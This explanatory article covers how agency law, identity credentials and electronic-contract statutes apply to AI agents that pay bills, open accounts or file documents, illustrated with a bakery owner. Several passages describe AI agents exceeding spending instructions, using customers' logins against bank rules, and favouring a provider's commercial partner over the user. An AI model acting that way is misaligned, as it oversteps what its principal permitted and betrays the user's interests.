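# Legal authority and identity verification for AI agents dealing with banks, courts and public registries

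## What has to be settled when software acts for someone?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as paying a bill or filing a form, with little or no human review of each step. People and companies now use AI agents to deal with banks, courts, tax offices and company registries, all of which work under rules that lawmakers wrote for human beings. These dealings involve two old subjects, legal authority and identity verification. Legal authority is the power to do something that binds another person. Identity verification is the work an institution does to establish who is acting before it lets the act proceed. When a customer withdraws her own money, the bank teller only has to check her identity. If she sends somebody else, the teller also has to find out what that person may do.

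The subject became a practical dispute in American banking in October 2026. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that both banks, along with JPMorgan Chase, were limiting what outside AI agents could do in customers' accounts. Bank of America intends to keep its restriction while it works out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI agent authorises. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises such a system and who pays when something goes wrong.

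### Maria's bakery

Maria owns a small bakery and runs it as a company. She gives an AI agent four jobs: pay the bakery's invoices of up to $2,000, open a savings account, file the company's annual report with the state registry, and answer a small court claim from a customer.

The instruction is short, as real instructions are, and it leaves gaps that a human assistant would also face. It is unclear whether the $2,000 applies to each invoice or to the month's total, whether the AI agent may pay a $3,000 bill in two halves, and whether it should admit the customer's claim or fight it.

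Maria's message raises four questions. Identity is the question of who is acting, and authority is the question of what Maria permitted. Attribution is the question of whose act it is in law, which a court answers by treating an act done through software as the act of a particular person. Liability is the question of who bears the loss if the act turns out badly. These questions have to be kept separate when an AI agent is involved, because an institution can get one right and another wrong. They are easy to confuse because the answers nearly always coincide when a person acts for herself.

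Suppose a flour mill bills the bakery for $2,600 and the AI agent pays. The bank has identified its customer correctly, since the order came through the bakery's own login, but it has let through a payment that Maria never permitted, because she told only the AI agent about the $2,000 limit. Panellists discussed this gap in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. A bank may see what an AI agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) treats this as a problem of proof, because evidence that a linked account acted is not evidence that the person behind it intended that particular transaction. The problem has already occurred in small purchases. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai,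 2025) cites a shopping bot that bought its user a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Say Maria has told the bank about her limit and the bank enforces it. A thief who has stolen her password sends himself $1,900. The payment is within the limit, but Maria never authorized the thief to act for her.

Errors of attribution are easier to miss. The AI agent applies for the savings account. The bank checks Maria's passport, confirms with her that she asked for an account, and opens one in her own name. It has identified the right human being, and her permission is real, but it has mistaken the company's application for hers. The company is legally a separate person, so the bakery's savings will sit in an account that the bakery does not own.

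Finally, suppose a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for $1,800 and the AI agent pays it. Even if the bank is right to treat the payment as the bakery's, the bakery does not necessarily have to absorb the loss. Who bears it can depend on factors unrelated to who acted or with whose permission. For example, PYMNTS notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an AI agent's purchase. Large US banks have told customers that they are on their own if a hacker takes over their AI agent or it makes a mistake, as Collins reported in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney, however, told the Clearing House conference that AI providers (the companies that make or run AI agents) should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Both are statements of position and do not settle the law.

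### Principals and legal agents

Courts have long dealt with most of these questions under agency law, which governs people acting through other people. American courts often take its rules from the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person agrees. That other person is the legal agent, as distinct from the software that programmers call an agent.

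Kleinberger's law school textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) gives everyday examples of legal agency. When a building manager checks and accepts a student's application to rent a flat, the building's owner has a tenant. The owner is the principal and the manager is the legal agent. Bank tellers are legal agents of their bank. Organisations can be principals or agents, so Maria, who runs the bakery company, is a legal agent of the company. If she hires a bookkeeper to pay the invoices, the bookkeeper becomes another legal agent. Kleinberger flatly denies that a program can be a legal agent, but this is disputed.

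Two parties can form an agency relationship without signing anything or using the word "agency". Courts look at what the parties said and did, and ask how a reasonable person would have understood it. If a landowner writes to a broker asking him to sell her land, and he puts up a "For Sale" sign in response, he has agreed to act for her.

Kleinberger also recommends asking whether X is Y's agent for the purposes of a stated consequence, rather than simply whether X is Y's agent. In his example from *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Jaggers hands Pip £500 from a secret benefactor but declines to carry back Pip's thanks. Jaggers is the benefactor's legal agent for delivering money, but apparently not for receiving messages. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper's authority to pay the bakery's bills does not include authority to settle a lawsuit for it.

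The extent of a legal agent's power depends first on actual authority. An agent has it when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to act as she does. Riedl and Desai use the case of an assistant whose employer wants a document sent by overnight mail, to arrive by 10 a.m. and cost no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. The employer never named a carrier, so the assistant has implied authority, a part of actual authority, to make a reasonable choice. She may well choose UPS if she has reason to doubt the Postal Service. If she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself. This test would settle much of what Maria left unsaid if she had hired a human bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who had heard her set a $2,000 limit could not reasonably think she wanted a $3,000 bill paid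 in two halves.

Apparent authority protects the third party in a deal. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Actual authority also depends on a reasonable belief, but the belief is the legal agent's rather than the third party's (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2024).

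Suppose Maria tells a flour mill that Tom, the manager of her bakery, does the ordering. She later tells Tom privately to order nothing above $500, but he orders $800 worth. Tom had no actual authority for that order and breached his duty to follow instructions, so Maria can take the matter up with him. The order still binds the bakery, because Tom had apparent authority and the mill didn't know about the limit. Under the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the mill can no longer reasonably believe that Tom acts for the bakery, so his orders can bind it even after Maria dismisses him and ends his actual authority. But Tom cannot create apparent authority merely by telling a mill that has never heard from Maria that he buys for her.

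An act that falls outside both kinds of authority generally binds nobody to the deal. Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of cross-border commercial law, states the rule in much the same form as the American sources. The principal can still make the deal binding by approving it later, which is called ratification. If Tom buys a second-hand dough mixer without authority, and Maria tells the seller she will keep it, the bakery owes the price. DeMott's *Ratification* describes the doctrine as a one-sided expression of assent by the principal, with the same effect as if the legal agent had held actual authority at the time. DeMott, who was the Reporter (chief drafter) for the Restatement, finds ratification "somewhat ragged" as theory.

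Ratification also has limits in practice. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company called AC Referral sent an unlawful advertising text message, and the recipient sued five other businesses, arguing that they had ratified it. The federal appeals court rejected that argument because AC Referral had neither been their legal agent nor claimed to be, so they had nothing to ratify.

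For some acts, neither permission nor approval is enough. Under the Restatement, when the law requires a person to do something herself, performance by a legal agent does not count as performance by the principal. Paying the mill is plainly not such an act, but signing the annual report or answering the court claim might be, depending on the rules of the registry and the court.

### Three ways in

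An institution can apply these rules only to what it can observe, and that depends on how the AI agent reaches it.

The crudest way for an AI agent to act for someone is to use that person's own login. Maria gives the agent her username and password, and it clicks through the bank's website as she would. The bank may notice hints, such as odd timing or an unfamiliar device, but the login itself identifies only Maria. It doesn't show that software is acting, whose software it is, or what she told it to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and treats its opacity to outside services as a source of both security risks and gaps in accountability. The login may also give the agent far more access than the job needs. An agent that Maria sent to pay one invoice could reach every account and every payee.

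Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news outlet Axios, that large American banks were detecting AI agents inside customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission but against the bank's rules. Some agents had also contacted call centres. Many banks could not tell whether the user was directing the activity, and one executive said that banks struggle to distinguish an agent authorised by the customer from one that has broken in. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". However, the bank may have missed some if agents using a customer's login are hard to recognise.

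A second way is to use a data or payment interface with limited permissions. Maria approves a particular app on a screen that the bank controls, without giving the app her password. The bank then issues the app a token, a string of data that opens only certain functions. Many of the "allow this app to access your account" screens on the web use OAuth 2.0, the common standard for this. The bank can see which customer gave the permission, which app holds it and what it covers, and Maria can withdraw it without changing her password. Banks are fairly comfortable with read-only access, which they already grant to budgeting programs such as Quicken. Albu reports that Citi bars AI agents from logging in but lets customers share limited read-only data through certain open banking providers, firms that connect accounts to outside apps. Through such a channel, Maria's AI agent could check whether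 the bakery has enough money for the mill's invoice but could not pay it.

The bank learns which app is connecting, but not who is operating it. A token that Maria approved for an accounting program looks the same whether she or an AI agent is using the program. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth 2.0 and similar standards rest on assumptions about human users that do not hold for AI agents. Unless engineers adapt these standards, the agent either replays the user's token, which is impersonation again, or works from a fixed and overly broad key. A limited interface therefore caps the damage, but does not by itself reveal whether a person or an agent is using it.

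The third way is to give the AI agent its own credential, which is data that proves a fact about its holder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends an access token with separate fields identifying the user who delegated the authority and the AI agent that received it. The bank's records would then show that a particular AI agent acted for the bakery, whereas a borrowed login would show only "Maria". This matters to the institution as well as to later investigators because, according to Riedl and Desai, a third party needs to know who the principal is to decide whether to do business at all.

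But a token that names the AI agent and whoever it acts for does not show what the agent is allowed to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. The bank could be certain that the AI agent works for the bakery and still not know about the $2,000 limit. To inform the bank, the credential must either include the limit or come with a mandate, a signed and machine-readable statement of what the AI agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when. Someone must also keep a running record of spending and withdrawn permissions. If the $2,000 is a monthly total, the bank needs to know what the AI agent has already spent elsewhere, and if Maria withdrew her permission on Monday, the bank needs to find out before Tuesday's payment.

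*AI Identity* describes a "triangle of trust" between user, AI agent and service, in which each pair must establish trust separately. The bank's long relationship with Maria is therefore not evidence that it can trust the software acting in her name. More checks are needed when AI agents subcontract. If Maria's AI agent passes the annual report to a second one that specialises in company filings, the registry has to verify both the handover from Maria to the first agent and the handover from the first agent to the second. No standard format exists yet for recording such a chain. According to *AI Identity*, both an American government standards project and industry guidelines regard this gap as an obstacle to adoption by businesses.

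## Is an AI agent an agent in the legal sense?

An AI agent is not a legal agent under current American law. Under the Restatement, only persons can be agents, and computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. Scholars still return to agency law, partly because an AI agent does much of what a legal agent does. They also want to know what should replace the rules that would protect Maria from a careless or disloyal bookkeeper, since those rules apply only to legal agents.

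### Assent, benefit and control

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, agency requires that both sides assent and that the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

Maria assented by typing the instruction. Whether the AI agent assented is harder to establish. An AI agent that replies "I'll take care of it" and starts paying invoices behaves much like the broker with the "For Sale" sign. But the broker could have refused, and he took on duties by going ahead. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human. People build and launch it without needing its agreement. Some advocates of the agency approach reply that the agent's agreement hardly matters in electronic commerce, where disputes are between the principal and the third party. That reply works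 well enough for deciding whether the flour mill gets paid, but it doesn't help Maria hold the AI agent to a duty, because there must be someone who can owe that duty.

Whether an AI agent acts on Maria's behalf depends on who deployed it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, gives the example of a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The software works for the airline, so the traveller is at best a third party, however helpful the software is. Likewise, if Maria orders flour through the mill's assistant, the assistant acts for the mill. The AI agent that pays her bills comes closer to the definition, since it spends the bakery's money on the bakery's debts. But the law also requires a legal agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own.

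Control requires that the principal can assess the agent's work, give it new instructions and end the relationship. Maria can do the last two quickly. Assessing the work is harder if the AI agent acts quickly or in ways she wouldn't anticipate. Unpredictability does not disqualify the AI agent, though, because human agents are unpredictable too. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's remark that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A bigger difficulty is that Maria shares control with companies she may never have heard of. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third may add its own instructions and tools. Cheong and co-authors point out that developers' instructions override users' for safety and security reasons.

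### Persons and instruments

The definition also requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines persons as individuals, governmental entities, and organisations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and "[a]t present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Animals and inanimate objects cannot be principals or agents either. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), notes that the supporting material includes a case about whether a dog could be a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute.

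Kolt takes the words "at present" to suggest that advances in technology could produce a different rule, and notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. Powell argues that the drafters had simple automated programs in mind. On this view, systems that can handle situations their makers did not anticipate deserve recognition as persons, because personhood should depend on autonomy.

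Powell's argument puts more weight on autonomy than section 1.04 does. The test in section 1.04 is whether an entity can hold rights and owe obligations, and becoming more capable does not give a model assets to pay damages. Corporations have legal capacity because legislatures gave it to them, and a legislature could in principle do the same for software.

By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. North Dakota excludes it from the definition of a person, while Utah bars governmental entities from granting or recognising its personhood. These laws make it harder for a court in those states to rely on the words "at present" to recognise an AI system as a legal agent, but they do not settle whether a user is legally responsible for what an AI agent does.

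Software may be able to act as a legal agent indirectly, by controlling a company. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to set up a limited liability company with no members and put software in control of it. The company, as a legal person, could be a legal agent, and the software would direct its actions. A statute that denies personhood to software does not obviously prevent this, although legislatures could prevent it by amending their company laws.

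Personhood could also make it easier for people to avoid responsibility. When a customer sued Air Canada over a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl worry that legal personhood for software would bring liability shields that erode accountability.

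### Tool or agent by analogy?

The main attraction of treating software as only an instrument is that its acts are then the user's acts. When Maria schedules a payment in her bank's app, nobody asks whether the app had authority to send it. Bayern, whose work Kolt surveys, thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the legal response to unexpected acts by algorithms.

Simon Chesterman, another scholar whom Kolt quotes, makes a more specific objection. When a principal escapes a deal because a human agent lacked authority, the third party can often sue the agent instead, but software has no money and can't be sued. If Maria could disown an order because her AI agent lacked authority, the mill might have nobody to hold liable. Agency law would therefore be least useful when an AI agent strayed furthest from its instructions.

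In August 2026, a federal appeals court treated an AI agent as a tool in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court held that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-hacking claim because the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court left its ruling in place in September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). The decision is good evidence that judges find it natural to view AI agents as tools, but it concerns only the meaning of "access" in hacking law. The judges expressly left other contexts open, including tort claims.

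The tool view is less convincing when the software has to use discretion. Matthew Scherer, also in Kolt's survey, points out that under agency law, agents are already expected to decide how to carry out a task, and sometimes even to act against instructions, while the law on tools has no equivalent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest early case for using agency law in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, which suggested that the law could treat such programs as "constructive agents". Their aim was more to protect the people who use and deal with the programs than to give the programs rights, and they drew on rules that courts already know how to apply. Kolt suggests that this position could be reconciled with its critics by treating agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for agency rules as the software becomes more autonomous. That is appealing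 in theory, but a mill deciding whether to ship flour can't easily tell how autonomous its customer's software is.

More recent writers borrow less from agency law. Kolt, for example, uses it as an "analytic lens" and does not directly examine whether it applies to AI agents. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, but doesn't say which platforms are acceptable, when the AI agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law has long addressed all of these questions. Kolt is more doubtful about its remedies, since financial penalties and social sanctions may have no effect on software.

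Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties such as the mill. In their 2025 paper, Riedl and Desai had similarly argued that computer science paid too little attention to third parties and to loyalty.

### Loyal to whom?

The analogy with a human agent is most likely to mislead people about loyalty. A human agent normally owes loyalty to one principal and may serve others with conflicting interests only if everyone consents. An AI agent follows rules from its trainers, hosts and providers as well as its user. Cheong and co-authors argue that people who hear the word "agent" may assume that the software owes them loyalty and will answer for its mistakes. The assumption of loyalty is tempting because software has no career to advance or debts to pay.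 Making an AI agent perfectly obedient to its user would create a different problem, because it would then carry out illegal or harmful orders.

Under these arguments, a person or company could still be Maria's legal agent. Cheong and co-authors consider an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch authors' manuscripts to publishers. LitAI could be the author's legal agent, because a company can owe duties. The software could not be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. The duty would then fall on a company that can be sued, but the company may use its terms of service to narrow what it owes. Lawyers and other licensed professionals have less freedom to do this, because outside bodies can also discipline them.

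In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are shadow principals, with a persistent and largely hidden influence on what the software does even while it appears to act for the user. Agency law has rules for hidden principals. If Tom buys a mixer for the bakery without mentioning the bakery, the bakery is an "undisclosed principal", and the seller can hold Tom to the deal. Lee's shadow principals do not fit this rule well, because the provider of Maria's AI agent may have shaped which mill the software tends to choose but isn't secretly buying flour for itself.

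Suppose the provider earns a commission when users buy from a particular mill, and its software ranks that mill first. A human bookkeeper who secretly took such a commission would breach the duty of loyalty. On the tool view, Maria chose the mill, using software that happened to favour it. Lee's account describes this situation better than the tool view, though it leaves open how much influence should make a provider legally responsible. Lee would keep agency law and adapt it to deal with such companies.

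The Perplexity decision leaves room for such a development. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that the opinion invites courts to examine what providers do to help their users. A provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" could become the legally relevant actor. Goldman expects this to lead to inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

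### What software engineering can supply

Desai and Riedl think engineers have already solved several problems that agency law handles with duties and penalties. Much of their argument relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another in an agreed form. An AI agent instructed to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 a pint can do so only if the shop's systems accept its request. Desai and Riedl use this point to respond to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who has warned that an AI agent might order a thousand pizzas.

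Some of these controls could work better than the law does with people. A human agent who must report to the principal can conceal things and hope not to be caught, but reporting can be built into software, leaving it little room to disobey. Agency law also relies largely on agents to be honest with third parties about whom they represent, but a well-designed system could require an AI agent to send its user's identity and spending limit before the seller accepts an order.

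But these controls protect Maria only if someone has built them and the AI agent has to use them. An AI agent that logs in with her password and clicks through a website may bypass an interface designed for software. The seller's cooperation also doesn't help much if the seller benefits from the mistake. For example, a pizzeria might gladly accept a mistaken order for a thousand pizzas if the payment clears.

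Desai and Riedl acknowledge that engineering can do less to ensure loyalty. A payment interface can block an order above $2,000, but it cannot detect whether the AI agent chose a mill for Maria's benefit or for the provider's. Desai and Riedl propose bringing fiduciary duties into value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values. They call this "soft law", meaning it sets expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. If this alignment fails, Maria still needs a legal claim against someone.

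### When the AI agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose Maria lets her AI agent order up to $2,000 worth of flour at a time, and it orders $2,600 worth. The table compares the tool view with two ways of applying agency rules.

| Question | The AI agent is a tool | Agency rules apply to the AI agent by analogy | The provider is Maria's legal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind the bakery? | Yes, as the bakery's own act | Only if there was apparent authority or Maria ratifies the order | Only if there was apparent authority or Maria ratifies the order |
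| Who owes the bakery loyalty? | Nobody, unless the provider has promised it | Nobody, unless the law places the duty on a person or company | The provider, so far as its terms allow |
| Whom can the mill pursue if the order does not bind the bakery? | The question does not arise | Possibly nobody | Possibly the provider |

The first row often matters less than it seems to. If Maria told the mill that the AI agent does her ordering but didn't mention the limit, the mill can probably rely on apparent authority, and the bakery has to pay under any of these views. The views differ if the mill knew about the limit. Maria could then use agency rules to argue that the order exceeded her instructions, while on a strict tool view she would need another argument, such as one based on contract law's rules on mistakes. Statutes on electronic contracts may also settle the matter, regardless of whether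 the software is a legal agent.

The authority rules are awkward to apply to software because actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, and it is unclear what a court should examine instead. A court might ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same message. Under that test, Maria could object to the $3,000 bill being paid in two halves.

The second row matters more when the AI agent stayed within its limit but served Maria badly. A human bookkeeper owes her loyalty and reasonable care, must pass on relevant information, and must keep the bakery's money separate from his own. If he is disloyal, he may lose his pay and owe punitive damages. If the AI agent is a tool and the provider is not her legal agent, Maria can rely only on the provider's terms and any other law that makes providers liable.

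India's agency rules are in a statute, the Indian Contract Act of 1872. Under section 184, any person can be an agent in dealings between the principal and third parties, but a minor or a person of unsound mind cannot become responsible to the principal. The Act thus separates the power to bind a principal from the ability to owe duties to one. This separation could help software, which has trouble mainly with the duties, but only if software counts as a "person". Harshita Singh Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, reads the word as referring to a natural person and concludes that an AI agent cannot contract in its own right. Patel asks instead whether the law can trace the AI agent's conduct to whoever authorised its use.

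Patel imagines a user who tells an AI agent to buy office supplies for less than ₹50,000. A purchase at ₹48,000 is within the instruction. But the AI agent might instead buy a single item for ₹200,000 because it would be better value in the long run. If the Contract Act's rule on excess authority applied, the user would not have to accept this purchase, because the authorised part of the deal can't be separated from the rest. Patel doubts that this rule will be easy to apply to software that misreads a general goal, and suggests that courts also consider whether the user could have foreseen the error, what safeguards were in place, and what the seller knew about the AI agent's authority.

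## When does a contract made by an AI agent bind its user?

American legislatures dealt with contracts made by software long before programs could shop from a one-line instruction. The main text in most states is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress followed in June 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, now the U.S. Code's chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A state that adopts UETA in its standard form can replace the federal rule with it, so E-SIGN matters most where a state has not done so.

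Both statutes aim only to stop people from escaping a contract on the ground that it is electronic or was made by software. UETA's drafters stressed that it was not a general contracting statute, and they left most of the hard questions to the ordinary law of contract, agency and mistake.

### Contracts that no human being reviewed

Section 2(6) of UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages, without a person reviewing what it does. An AI agent that orders flour easily fits this definition, although the drafters mostly had simpler systems in mind. In their example, a carmaker's computer sends an order for parts when it receives information within preset limits, and the supplier's computer accepts the order because it falls within its own preset limits.

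Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. Massachusetts, for example, enacted the rule in the same words (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*). The drafters said that the intention a contract needs comes from the way people program and use the machine, in answer to the objection that a machine has no intention.

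That answer fits the carmaker's case better than Maria's. The carmaker's staff chose the stock level and the size of the order, whereas Maria typed a sentence and left the AI agent to pick the mill, the grade of flour and the number of bags. In 1999 the drafters wrote that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but they did not suggest what the new reading should be.

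UETA applies only between parties who have each agreed to deal electronically. Section 5 lets a court infer that agreement from their conduct. The drafters thought that someone who hands out a business card with an email address may have agreed to receive business messages there. A mill that takes orders through its website has clearly agreed. Section 5 does not require the mill to know it would be dealing with software, so its consent to electronic dealing probably covers orders from AI agents as well. The mill may still refuse to deal electronically in later transactions, and it cannot waive that right by agreement.

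UETA covers sales of goods but excludes the commercial law on cheques and bank transfers. It therefore applies to Maria's order for flour, but other rules govern the payment.

### Whose act was it?

Section 14 of UETA establishes only that a contract "may be formed". Whether the contract binds Maria's bakery depends on attribution, which both statutes define circularly or not at all. Under section 7001(h) of E-SIGN, a contract does not fail solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but the section does not define that phrase. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which leaves open when an agent's action counts as that person's act.

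The drafters' comments are more helpful than the text. The drafters write that a person's acts include those of her human agents and those of her electronic agent, which they call her tool. In their three examples, a purchase order counts as the buyer's when she types her name on it, when an employee does so with her authority, and when her computer issues it because she programmed it to order goods within particular parameters. Even the third example does not quite cover an order for $4,000 of flour against a $2,000 limit, because that order is outside the parameters.

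Two remarks in the drafters' introduction also appear to conflict. The drafters wrote that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human being reviewed them, but also that other law decides whether a record is attributable to someone. A sensible way to reconcile these remarks is that a court must attribute the act to some person, never to the machine, and that other law determines which person and with what consequences. The comments mention the person "operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same business. Maria operates her AI agent, but the provider built it, and UETA gives no rule for choosing between them.

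Signatures raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign", and a shopper signs this way by clicking "I agree" at the end of an online order. When an AI agent clicks, a court has to find the intent in what Maria did earlier. That is easy for the purchase itself, since she asked for flour, but harder for a term she had no reason to expect, such as monthly renewal. Under Section 14, she can't object solely because no human read the terms, but ordinary contract law, including its rules against unfair surprises, still governs the content of the contract. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity decision of August 2026 doesn't resolve this, because it concerned access to computers rather than assent to terms.

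The mill also has to prove that the order came from the bakery. Section 9 lets it use any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure works well. Encryption, a PIN and a confirming telephone call can all be security procedures. The drafters gave these procedures no special legal force, so proof that the order came through the bakery's login does not create a presumption against Maria. If she claims that a hacker placed the order, a court weighs the strength of the login along with the other evidence.

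### Can a user undo her own AI agent's mistake?

Section 10(2) of UETA protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". This wording doesn't support some commentators' description of section 10 as a way for users to undo mistakes by their own AI agents. If Maria types 1,000 bags instead of 100 into the mill's automated ordering system, she may be able to cancel, but if her AI agent makes the same mistake, section 10(2) does not apply because the error is not hers. In their comments, the drafters called a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error" and left it to the rest of the section and the general law of mistake.

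Maria could not rely on section 10 by arguing that she made the error herself when she phrased her instruction badly. The section requires an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, and she was dealing with her own. Arguing that the AI agent really belongs to the provider would not help either, because section 10 concerns errors in messages between the parties to a transaction, and the provider is not a party to the sale of flour.

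Even where the right exists, the individual loses it if the electronic agent gave her a chance to prevent or correct the error, for instance through a screen that repeats the order and asks for confirmation. She must also report the error promptly on learning of it, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and not have benefited from what she received. Maria would lose the right if she had already baked with the flour.

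Section 10(2) may work against people who use AI agents. Suppose a miller who trades in her own name is typing messages to Maria's AI agent and offers flour at $4 a bag when she means $40. The agent accepts at once. The miller is an individual who made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, so she may be able to cancel unless the agent gave her a chance to correct the price. The drafters wanted to give businesses that use electronic agents a reason to let people correct their errors. They were probably thinking of online shops, but the wording also covers buyers.

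Section 10(1) is more promising for Maria. It applies when two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, one follows it, and the other doesn't but would have caught the error by following it. The party who followed the procedure may then cancel, whether a human or a machine made the mistake. If the bakery and the mill had agreed that the mill would check every order against a spending limit on file, and the mill skipped the check, the bakery would have a good argument for cancelling. Without such an agreement, the law of mistake governs the dispute under section 10(3). The parties can't contract out of section 10(3) or the individual's right to cancel under section 10(2).

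### Quoine v B2C2: trades at 250 times the market price

The law of mistake usually depends on what the parties knew when they made the contract. This test is hard to apply when programs make the contract while neither party is watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency trades that programs made overnight.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, continually placing offers to buy and sell so that other traders could always find a deal. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program, so the program stopped placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

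B2C2, an English company, also traded on the exchange through a program. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written nearly all of it. The program normally calculated its prices from other traders' orders. If there were too few orders, it would offer to sell ether at a fallback price Boonen had set of 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the nearly empty list of orders, that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have sold for about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. One of the customers, a firm called Pulsar, owned only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine noticed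 the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing Quoine's terms, under which a completed order was irreversible.

Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. English courts seem to doubt that they have this equitable power.

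Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They readily found that contracts existed, although neither side knew in advance that a trade would occur or at what price. They drew on a 2007 English case in which insurers were liable on policies that software had issued automatically, even if the insurers did not yet know about them.

To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at the state of mind of Boonen, the programmer. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he wrote the program to take advantage of this. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the trade, so the test would also cover someone who discovered such a mistake later and left the program running to exploit it. Boonen fell outside the test because his choice of fallback price was opportunistic but not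 sinister. The trial judge had accepted that he chose it mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 in strange market conditions.

The majority also held that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contracts. The trading programs had worked as intended, and the trades were made at the agreed prices. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. This holding may matter more for AI agents than the test of the programmer's knowledge, because a user whose AI agent does something odd has often made the same kind of mistake, about how software would behave. In Singapore, that is not enough to make a contract void.

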